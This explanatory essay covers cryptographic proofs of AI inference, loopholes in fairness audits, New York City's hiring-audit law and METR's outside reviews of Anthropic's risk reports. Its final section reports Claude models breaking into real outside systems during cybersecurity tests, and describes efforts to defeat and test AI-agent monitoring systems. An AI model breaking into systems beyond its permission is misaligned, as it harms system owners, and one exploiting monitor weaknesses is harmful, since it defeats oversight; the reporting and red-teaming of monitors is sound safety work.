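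4. The provider produces a proof that it knows weights that match the commitment and satisfy all the equations for this question and answer.

5. The customer's software checks the proof and confirms that the commitment belongs to the advertised model. *NanoZK* (2026), a design that proves each layer of a model separately, includes this comparison as an explicit step.

Most of this work exists because model weights are secret. As *zkComposer* (2026) points out, users who had the weights could rerun the model and compare answers.

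The fourth step relies on a way to check a long sum without adding it up, called the sumcheck protocol. It suits AI models because they mostly multiply large grids of numbers, and each entry in the result is a sum. Suppose a sum has four terms, 2, 4, 6 and 3, and the provider correctly claims that the total is 15. The first two terms add up to 6 and the last two to 9, so the provider sends the line

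$$s(x) = 6 + 3x$$

which equals 6 at $x=0$ and 9 at $x=1$. The verifier confirms that 6 and 9 make 15. It then picks a random number $r$ and asks the provider to prove the value of $s(r)$, which is itself a sum of only two terms.

A provider that claimed a total of 16 would have to send a different line, such as $6+4x$. Two different lines meet at most at one point, here at $x=0$. For any other $r$, the provider has to defend a false value, and the same thing happens in the next round. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. At the end, the verifier compares a single number with the commitment. Real systems use curves as well as lines, and choose $r$ from a range so large that a false total has a negligible chance of passing.

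Translating a model's computation into equations needs as much care as the proof. To save time, many systems do arithmetic modulo a large prime, which means that numbers start again from zero when they reach the prime. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a prime of about two billion. An equation can hold modulo the prime but be false for ordinary numbers, which would let a dishonest provider change the computation and still pass the check. Solberg therefore has to show that no quantity in the model gets large enough to wrap around.

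### What the proofs cost

A year ago, these proofs looked prohibitively slow. *DiFR* (2025) cited a system that needed about 2,646 seconds to prove each token (a word or part of a word) for a seven-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a 2,000-token answer would have taken two months. Solberg now proves 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics card, for 6.4 cents. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves whole answers from much smaller models on ordinary processors. Anthropic's FlashProve, which Solberg compares with Sable, handles the largest model of the three.

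| System | Model | Parameters | Proving speed | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | 270 million | 86 tokens a minute | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 401 billion, about 16 billion of them active for each token | 1,024 tokens in about 9 seconds on average, in batches of 24 | Yes |

The three systems prove different things. A Sable proof covers every token of the reply, the random choices between words, and the decision to stop. But each proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would be enough to expose a secret model. By default, a FlashProve proof covers one token, the model's top choice after a given passage.

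Checking a proof takes much less computation than producing one. A Sable proof takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core, and a DeepProve proof takes between 1 and 3.7 seconds. Producing a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. A service that gave a million 4,096-token answers a day would pay about $64,000 a day to prove them all and need about 1,070 graphics cards running continuously.

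The provider could instead prove a random 1% of its million answers for $640. If it had used the wrong model for 1,000 of the million, the sample would have a more than 99.99% chance of including at least one of them. This works only if someone else draws the sample after the provider has given its answers.

Another way to reduce the work of proving is to prove only randomly chosen parts of a single answer. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) tried this on a model with 70 billion parameters. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) proposes a version that tolerates some error. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and always pass. Lowering the tolerance to 10% makes a proof take more than six times as much work.

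Song's default settings also show what it costs to do without an inspector. If half the work is bad, 40 random checks would all miss it less than once in a trillion times. Song uses 105 checks in each of three groups, because the provider's own software derives the draw from its commitment. A cheating provider could keep making slightly different commitments in private until it got a lucky draw. Song allows for $2^{64}$ attempts, which leaves a chance of about

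$$2^{64} \times 2^{-105} = 2^{-41}$$

or one in two trillion. An inspector who made the draw after receiving a single commitment would need far fewer checks.

Some methods need less computation than full cryptographic proofs but rest on other kinds of trust, including attested chips and statistical tests of the answers. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes one of the least computationally demanding methods. The provider commits to the intermediate values of a computation, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and reveals only a few of them. A full proof for the same model took 388 seconds. The method's security depends on different models producing recognisably different values, an assumption the researchers support with experiments.

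Proofs of training are much less practical. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models of three to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, proving a month-long training run would take more than 80 years on the same hardware. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids this by proving that a finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs an auditor chose. The survey reports that this takes about two minutes for 13 billion parameters and a 512-token input. But this proof does not show how much computing power the company used or what data it trained on, which many proposed rules concern.

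### Proving things about a stand-in

Most of these systems prove statements about a model that differs slightly from the one companies normally run. Commercial models use rounded arithmetic, but the proofs need exact integers, so researchers build an integer version of the model.

In Solberg's tests on Wikipedia text, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same top token as the original 86.3% of the time. Mismatches are often minor, since two tokens can be almost equally good. The integer versions of two related models scored within two percentage points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic. But if a provider serves the original and proves the integer version, the proof is about a model its customers never use. Solberg therefore says the provider must serve the integer version and tell customers how accurate it is.

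Song proposes leaving the commercial model unchanged and checking that each sampled computation is within the rounding error expected from a machine that runs the model correctly. This avoids the need for a stand-in model, but the check has to accept any result within that margin. The method is also at an earlier stage, and a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters takes 450 seconds.

### A fair model for the auditor

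Suppose a lender must keep the gap in approval rates between two groups of applicants below five percentage points. An auditor supplies 1,000 past applications, 500 from each group. The lender commits to model A and proves that the model approves 300 people in the first group and 290 in the second. The gap is two percentage points, so the model passes without the auditor seeing its weights.

Such a proof is practical for a model of this kind. *FairZK* (Zhang and Dong, 2025) proved the fairness of a 47-million-parameter model in 343 seconds, although it calculates fairness from the weights and summary facts about the applicants rather than from a list of test cases.

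The lender then installs model B, which approves 60% of the first group and 40% of the second. The proof about model A is still valid, and would be even if the lender had deleted model A. Showing that the proof applies to the model in use takes several more steps, most of which can't be left to the lender.

| Step | Who would run it | What the lender could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| A public register of commitments, with the audit of each model and its dates of use | The regulator | Give the auditor one commitment and customers another |
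| A proof with every decision | The lender | Decide with model B |
| A check of the proofs against the register | Applicants' software, a consumer group or the regulator | Send worthless proofs |
| A rule for missing or failed proofs | The regulator or a court | Blame a technical fault every time |

Few applicants would check a proof themselves, but it takes only a few to catch the lender. If 50,000 people from the second group apply in a year and resemble those in the audit, model B refuses at least 9,000 whom model A would have approved. The lender cannot produce a valid proof that model A refused them. If each has a one-in-1,000 chance of checking, the probability that at least one does is more than 99.9%. The lender could avoid detection by using model A for anyone who asks for a proof, so it must send a proof with every decision, before it knows who will check.

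Anyone who finds a bad proof also needs somewhere to report it. As with chips that stop responding, the regulator would have to decide in advance how many failures it will accept before it inspects the lender's systems.

*Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) instead measures fairness on the real customers. Each customer's software sends the auditor a commitment to the query, so the provider cannot alter its record of queries before the audit. This would catch model B, because the audit would include the people it had refused. The auditor would still need a way to know that the customers are real, because a lender could invent a few thousand successful applicants from the second group.

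### Where a valid proof stops

Even if the lender serves the committed model to everyone, the audit data may be false or incomplete. Suppose the lender, rather than the auditor, assembles the 1,000 applications and tests model B. The model approves 300 of 500 people (60%) in the first group and 200 of 500 (40%) in the second. If the lender leaves out 155 of the 300 people refused in the second group, the approval rate for that group rises to 200 of 345, or 58%. Model B then passes with the same two-point gap as model A, and the proof is still mathematically correct.

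*Position* (2026), a paper on shared standards for AI governance, distinguishes integrity, which cryptography can guarantee, from truthfulness, which needs outside validation. Without that validation, the risk records it proposes could become "formally complete but substantively unreliable". Song makes the same distinction for AI systems that consult outside tools. A proof can show that the model used a tool's output, but not that the output was true.

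The committed model may also be only part of what decides the outcome. A lender's model might produce a score, which a separate program or a member of staff turns into a yes or no. If the lender raised the cut-off for one group, every proof about the score would still be valid. A language model's provider can change the hidden instructions or cut the time allowed for reasoning, so Song's design includes both in the commitment. Solberg notes a smaller example in FlashProve, where a reply that the provider has cut short passes as a complete one.

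Nor does a proof about a declared model rule out a secret second one, which is a matter for inspections and chip records.

The measured property may also differ from the one in the rule. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) engineered the training data, without breaking the cryptography, to obtain a certificate that a model was over 99% accurate on the audit data, although it was less than 30% accurate on fresh examples of the same kind. Many certification schemes prove only that the model did well on one fixed set of data, and a provider can build a model to do well on exactly that set.

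The defence is to have the provider commit to a model before the test is chosen. A model that is right 30% of the time has about a six-in-a-million chance of getting all of ten fresh examples right. But somebody other than the provider has to hold a supply of fresh, correctly labelled examples and keep it secret until the provider has committed. In medicine or lending, that means collecting new records about real people, which is slow and expensive.

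Fresh data would not settle what the law means by fairness. The law might require equal approval rates, which are easy to express in equations, or it might forbid refusing a woman whom the lender would have approved had she been a man. A model could meet the first standard and fail the second for many individuals. As in the English diesel case, the outcome would depend on the legal definition, and a proof would be valid under either definition.

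### The argument over misplaced trust

In *Don't Trust the Process*, Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) argue that the problem affects the whole field. Their paper, presented in June at a leading conference on fairness and accountability, covers statistical as well as cryptographic verification. They accept the case for verification, since competing AI companies may be tempted to misrepresent their systems and secrecy makes this easier.

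Before doing any mathematics, researchers building a verification tool have to turn a governance problem into something a computer can represent, which requires assumptions. Paris and colleagues use conceptual analysis to identify assumptions that the field shares but has not examined, and to test whether they are valid. They conclude that existing approaches "commit systematic fallacies", which dishonest developers and providers can exploit as loopholes. In their view, the result is misplaced trust in the checking process. They want researchers to work across disciplines and to develop non-technical verification alongside technical verification.

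The loan example shows how such a loophole can work. "The lender's decisions are fair" becomes "this model's approval rates differ by less than five points on this list", and each change in wording can help the lender meet the second claim without meeting the first. Luck and colleagues provide the best experimental support for the argument, because they attacked schemes that other researchers had proved secure under their own definitions.

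Those who build the proofs reasonably reply that the alternative is usually the company's word. Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, argues in Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* that evidence produced inside a cryptographic protocol "cannot be falsified", so regulators can trust the result without doing all the work. He also suggests that countries could exchange certificates that an international body would audit. In the loan example, the proofs expose a lender that swaps the model after committing to it, or that claims model A refused someone it would have approved. An auditor relying on the lender's own logs could miss both.

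The lender's proofs protect applicants only if a regulator keeps the register, somebody checks the proofs, and a failed check has consequences. These are all matters of policy, so Lagrange, the company that sells DeepProve, is wrong to treat policy and proof as alternatives when it complains that trust in AI today "relies on policy over proof".

The two camps overlap. Papernot co-wrote *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, and Paris, whose supervisors include cryptographers, is writing a doctorate on cryptographic verification of AI. Both sides accept that a model can pass an audit and misbehave afterwards. Luck and colleagues treat this as a fault in the security definitions, and offer stricter definitions and a template for protocols that meet them. Paris and colleagues think the field needs to change direction.

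The builders have the stronger case wherever the missing requirement can be stated mathematically. For example, "the model must do as well on fresh examples as on the audit set" is precise enough for a better protocol to meet. Paris and colleagues are more convincing on where the examples came from, which systems count as part of the decision, and what the law was meant to prevent. Those questions cannot be settled by a definition of security, and cryptographers are no better placed to answer them than anyone else.

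The remaining disagreement is about how regulators will use certificates. Papernot expects a certificate to save them work, which is a benefit if they spend the time on the questions the proof leaves open. The danger is that they will assume the certificate answers those questions too. A regulator could reduce this danger by requiring every certificate to state in plain words what the company has proved, next to the rule it is supposed to satisfy. The lender's certificate would state that model A's approval rates differed by two points among 1,000 people chosen by the auditor. If the rule beside it covered the lender's customers, an official could see the gap and ask whether the result holds for them.

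## New York City's audit law for hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 requires yearly bias audits of some hiring software. Unlike the lender in the last example, employers have a great deal of say in whether the rule covers them. An employer can keep the same software and conclude that it doesn't need an audit by changing what its recruiters do, or just by describing their work differently. It then has no need to fool an auditor with altered answers.

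### What the law requires

The New York City Administrative Code defines an automated employment decision tool as software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation. The software must also be used to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" about jobs.

An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that it uses the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, according to its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

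### The impact ratio

The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{group's selection rate}}{\text{highest group's selection rate}}$$

If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the selection rates are 50% and 30%, and the impact ratio for women is 30% divided by 50%, or 0.60. The auditor calculates a ratio for each of the two sexes, seven racial or ethnic categories, and 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, so one audit can report 23 ratios.

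The law sets no passing score. An employer whose tool scores 0.60 has to publish the figure but can keep using the tool. Publication still carries a risk, because a rejected applicant's lawyer would notice the figure, and federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination, although this "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb.

A good ratio can also mislead. Many tools score applicants without selecting them, and for these the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women do, the ratio is a perfect 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 15 of them are men, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.33.

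In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed all 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024. Employers and software vendors had published these audits in 44 reports. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so that the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.90, and also judges 20 people of unknown sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would be 45 of 120 and the ratio would be 0.75. On that extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios Gerchick and colleagues could test might fall below 0.8. If the applicants with missing data resembled the others, 28% would.

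The law lets employers pool data with others that use the same tool, so an audit may include little or no data from the employer that publishes it. Where there is too little real data, auditors may use test data. Some auditors generated applicants' scores at random, and those audits provide no information about the tool.

### How the same software can fall outside the law

Under the city's rules, a tool "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion only when the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

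Suppose two employers rent the same software and combine its score with two other marks.

| | Software's score | Recruiter's mark | Experience | Does the law apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 40% | 35% | 25% | Yes |
| Employer B | 35% | 40% | 25% | No |

Employer A needs a yearly audit and Employer B does not, although both will reject many of the same people. If B's recruiters see the software's score first and usually copy it, the software in effect determines 75% of the total. An inspector could discover this only from records of how often recruiters disagreed with the score.

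As with the company that splits into three to stay under a cap on chips, nobody has to lie. Some changes are genuine. An employer that gives its recruiters real authority relies less on the software, which the law's supporters might welcome. But outsiders can't distinguish a genuine change from new wording in a policy document, and the law provides no formal way to challenge the employer's conclusion.

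The narrow test came from DCWP's rules. When the agency proposed it, the civil liberties group CDT (2022) objected that it covered less than the law the council had passed. The final rules kept the test, as the law firm Proskauer noted.

### A search of 391 employers

In autumn 2023, about four months after enforcement began, 155 Cornell University students checked 391 employers for the documents the law requires (Wright and colleagues, 2024, *Null Compliance*). The employers were a random sample, drawn mostly from those that hired Cornell graduates, so the results may not apply to shops or warehouses. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages as a job seeker might. They did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

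The researchers checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask what they had missed. In total, they found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of these, 14 audits and 12 notices came from the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time.

The study cannot show whether the roughly 95% of employers without a published audit broke the law. An employer in this group may not use such software, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that its tool is outside the law's scope. It may also be waiting for an auditor, be withholding a finished audit, or have posted it somewhere hard to find. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether the employer has complied.

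Outsiders can count the published audits but not the employers with covered tools, so they can't calculate the compliance rate. Suppose five employers in 100 publish audits. If only those five have covered tools, everyone has complied, but if 50 employers have them, only a tenth have complied.

Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another used hiring software elsewhere but had chosen not to use it for jobs in New York City.

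### What the state's auditors found

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement in December 2025. The review covered the two years from July 2023 and called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law. When the state's auditors made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the agency. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells the bias audits the law requires and so would benefit from stricter enforcement.

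The main problem with complaints, which better call routing would not solve, is that applicants may not know that software scored them, because an employer that decides its tool is not covered sends no notice. Those who suspect it cannot see how much weight the score carried. Very few people complained during the two years, but this is not evidence that employers were complying.

DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors looked at the same companies and identified at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the companies' auditors, the data and the way companies published the results. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help with the review.

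The 32 companies came from lists, compiled at Cornell and by the American Civil Liberties Union, of companies that had already published audits. Even a perfect review could not have found an employer that published nothing, just as inspecting only the chips a company has declared cannot find undeclared ones.

The agency agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints better, check whether employers renew their audits, and ask for interviews and demonstrations of the software. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to look systematically for unreported violations, or to fully investigate the violations the auditors had identified. It cited limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, although so little searching would produce little evidence either way.

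Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the agency no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller's review, as Timko and Schmidt report it, found that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the agency rarely attempts it.

### A more aggressive agency in 2026

DCWP has since become much more active. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that Levine announced a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists in September 2026 to help build cases, and that the mayor plans to add 71 posts to a staff of 450. The commissioner can also issue subpoenas.

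That autumn the agency warned companies against using algorithms in ways that might harm workers. On 20 October it proposed a rule under which companies could not avoid liability under consumer protection law by blaming their technology. Neither step changes which hiring tools Local Law 144 covers. WilmerHale describes several of the agency's 2026 cases, but none under Local Law 144.

In one of those cases, a $131.5 million settlement requires the delivery company DoorDash to support a system that lets workers send details of their trips directly to the agency. The agency can then look for violations without depending on the company's own account. This suggests what it could do with a comparable source on how employers use hiring software, which it does not have.

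### Why so few employers publish audits

Surveys suggest that AI in recruitment is widespread, which makes it less likely that audits are rare because few employers use tools the law covers. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, while an industry report found that more than 98% of them use software to track job applications. Comparing these figures exaggerates the gap between the use of covered tools and auditing, because some tracking software only stores applications and not every large company hires in New York City.

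The most direct evidence is for the law's narrow scope, since 23 employers said the law did not apply to them. But they were deciding for themselves whether it covered them, and few employers in the sample replied.

Lawyers may also advise employers to keep their audits private. The law doesn't specify whether violations are counted per tool, per job posting or per applicant. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. An employer that estimated a 1% chance of that penalty would expect to lose about $5,500 a year, while publishing a ratio of 0.60 could help someone bring a much larger discrimination case.

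Some evidence supports this explanation. Several audit firms told researchers in a companion study that clients had paid for audits and then declined to publish them. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, although people in the audit industry thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would have ratios below that level. One employer had taken down an audit with low ratios for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool.

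However, 53% of the audits in the larger collection by Gerchick and colleagues had at least one ratio below 0.8. Each audit had up to 23 ratios, so most individual ratios could still be high, but many employers and vendors do publish results that a lawyer might prefer to hide.

Weak enforcement makes each of these choices safer. The most likely explanation is that the narrow definition gives many employers a plausible reason to do nothing, and the agency has rarely tested that reason. Legal advice probably explains the behavior of a smaller group that has already paid for audits. A shortage of auditors may have mattered in autumn 2023, but it is a much less convincing explanation a year later.

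DCWP could distinguish between these explanations by demanding records from a random sample of employers that hire in the city, including those that have published nothing.

| Main explanation | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| Little use | Few contracts for software that scores or ranks applicants |
| Narrow scope | Many such contracts, but the score is never the main factor |
| Legal advice | Finished audits that employers did not publish |
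| Weak enforcement | Covered tools that nobody has audited |

To check employers' claims that they are outside the law's scope, the agency would also need logs of scores and hiring decisions. A claim would be credible if recruiters often chose people the software had ranked low, but if they almost never did, the stated weights would be weak evidence for it. The agency could also ask audit firms how many audits they have completed, which would not take long because Gerchick and colleagues identified only 11 such firms.

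A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 may offer another test. It requires employers to notify people when a tool's output is a "substantial factor" in a decision, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). That standard appears broader than New York City's, since a factor can be substantial without being the heaviest. If national employers notify applicants about the same software in Connecticut but not in New York City, the narrower scope of the city's law would probably explain the difference, provided both governments enforce their laws about equally.

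### Making silence mean something

Wright and colleagues would apply the law to any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result. Employers A and B would then have the same duties. Some employers would have to audit tools that barely affect their decisions, and others might drop the software. It is unclear whether applicants would benefit if employers dropped it, because nobody has to audit the human recruiters who would replace it.

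Gerchick and colleagues want employers to register an audit with the agency before using a covered tool. They saw employers overwrite the previous year's audit with a new one at the same web address, which a public register would prevent. They also want audits to record the tool's version number, because without it nobody can tell whether the software has changed since the auditor tested it.

A register of covered tools would still omit employers that consider themselves exempt. The city could require those employers to file a short signed statement naming their hiring software and explaining why the law does not apply. Inspectors could check a sample of the statements against contracts and hiring records. An employer that filed nothing would be breaking the filing rule even if the law did not cover its software.

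## Outside review of AI companies' own safety claims

An employer covered by New York City's law must commission an independent audit and publish the results. An AI company has much more freedom when it assesses whether its models could cause a catastrophe. It writes its own risk report, invites a reviewer, decides which internal information to share, and often has a say in what the reviewer publishes. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's reports this way several times.

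The arrangement began with a trial run, in which *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the company's models posed a very low but not negligible risk of contributing to a catastrophe through actions nobody intended. METR saw drafts with and without redactions, and judged in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the redactions were justified on balance.

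Anthropic now plans a risk report every three to six months under its safety policy, but it wrote the policy and can change it. Anthropic promises in the policy only to "work towards a practice of" seeking outside review, as the blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

In May 2026, METR examined Anthropic's argument that AI that automates research posed very little risk of catastrophe. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that claim.

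### Two reviews in autumn 2026

Anthropic's next report came out on 14 August and covered the period to 15 July. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's response, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on 20 October. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. They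 also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Reassurance based on models' limited capabilities becomes outdated as the models improve. METR's next assessment of Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026), estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the rate of improvement on an index combining many benchmark scores was 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9.

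METR had very different access for the two autumn publications.

| | Review of 20 October | Assessment of 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| What METR worked from | Anthropic's internal risk report alone | Internal data and about 15 interviews, over 11 weeks |
| Access Anthropic refused | METR saw nothing beyond the report | A few requests for data it considered too sensitive |
| Anthropic's power over publication | Could redact or veto the review | Could redact any non-public information |
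| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The number of redactions doesn't reliably show how open a company has been. Anthropic removed nothing from the October review, but METR had seen little that Anthropic would need to remove.

The veto matters even though Anthropic did not use it, because readers never learn about a review that a company has blocked. If half of all reviews were critical and companies blocked half of those, two-thirds of the published reviews would be favourable. Reviewers can also get access without granting a veto. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) without any right to approve its publication.

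### Why Anthropic redacted the evidence

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said the details were redacted because they were commercially sensitive and because publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks METR is worried about. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries the full statement. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but thought Anthropic had made the right trade-off. McCandlish also agreed with many of METR's conclusions.

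METR recorded Anthropic's reasons without endorsing them. It said the public now has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", as The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

The roadmap argument is a good reason to keep the evidence off the internet, but a much weaker reason to keep it from a government agency or a second reviewer bound to secrecy. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the assessment at all, and suggests that Congress subpoena the full version, which is about 100 pages long.

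METR could also publish a cryptographic commitment to the full text. If Anthropic released the redacted pages a few years later, anyone could confirm that they matched what METR wrote in 2026.

### Whether Anthropic told METR the truth

Nothing published suggests that Anthropic lied to METR. It gave METR material that was less flattering than its public statements, which is some evidence of candour. In the public version of the August report, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the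 private version.

In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also found that the public report understated the acceleration overall. On 10 November, in a filing for its planned public offering, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, basing this more on what it expected from future models than on what it had observed in current ones.

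A company can also unknowingly give a reviewer a false account. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems. The search had missed a set of transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered this in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and then found a fourth incident. A reviewer who asked for the total in July would have been told three, in good faith. Preparing for outside review helped even before METR had read anything, because Anthropic had to go back to its records.

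### Whether METR would have noticed

In October, METR could check whether Anthropic's argument followed from its evidence, but not whether the evidence was accurate. METR would probably have missed a false figure that was consistent with the rest of the document.

In November, METR had a much better chance of detecting a false account, which would have had to fit benchmark scores, computing use, staff numbers and interviews. METR also had reason to discount what employees told it. In informal polls, staff said Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, and METR treated this as very loose evidence.

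But most of the material came through Anthropic. METR believes the two employees it worked with most closely know more than anyone else at the company about measuring the acceleration. Those employees also collected much of the data and did some of the analysis. Relying on them is efficient if they are honest and right, but could mislead METR if they aren't. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic for their benchmark scores. After the 2025 review, METR wrote that its practices at the time would not be robust to a developer that tried to game them.

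Giving reviewers the raw records would not solve the problem by itself. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. If each of the four incidents took up one transcript, the share in violation, $f$, is about eight in a billion. If METR had read 10,000 transcripts chosen at random, its chance of finding even one incident would have been about one in 12,000.

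Anthropic instead used an automated filter to flag transcripts that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million it flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This result is less reassuring if the filter and Claude often miss incidents, which a reviewer could test by planting some. If the search found all 50 planted incidents, the reviewer could be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 6% of similar incidents. It could still miss real incidents of a kind nobody thought to plant.

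METR has done something similar with monitoring. In early 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's publications list. In October, METR described a similar exercise at OpenAI, done with an employee of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Attacking a monitoring system gives reviewers direct evidence of what it misses, which they cannot get from reading the company's description of it.

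### What an outsider can tell

The public can read METR's conclusions, the list of evidence METR was and wasn't allowed to discuss, and its statement of whether the redactions affected its findings. METR negotiated the right to disclose this information. Without that right, readers could not have told whether an estimate had little evidence behind it or had strong evidence that was redacted.

Outsiders still can't check the estimate. Someone who looked only at released models could argue that Anthropic's rate of progress had barely changed, apart from one jump. The scores of unreleased models make that argument hard to defend, but those scores come from Anthropic. When METR included models from all developers, the estimated acceleration fell to 1.4 times. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier progress might have been understated, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than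 other developers' models. Outsiders have few ways to choose between these explanations.

Readers therefore have to judge METR. It relies on donations and takes no payment for its reviews, although companies give it free use of their models, which in November it used mostly for data analysis. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. But it still needs Anthropic's permission, and a reviewer who is too harsh may not be invited back. METR's criticisms in May and October suggest that this hasn't silenced it, but they don't show what a less well-funded or less well-known reviewer would have written.

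### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a scale that would tell readers how much weight an audit can bear.

| Level | Access and method | Protection against deception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A time-limited audit of particular systems, with some non-public information | Little, because the auditor relies heavily on the company's statements |
| 2 | More non-public information, and a look at the whole company | More, because the auditor checks more of the statements |
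| 3 | Deeper and more continuous access | Greater, but not designed for a company set on deceiving the auditor |
| 4 | Continuous verification, including short-notice visits and tests of sample hardware | Meant to withstand active deception by the company |

Auditors should be independent at every level, and the paper has an appendix on the dangers of letting the audited company pay them. METR is more financially independent than most commercial auditors would be, but Anthropic still controls its access.

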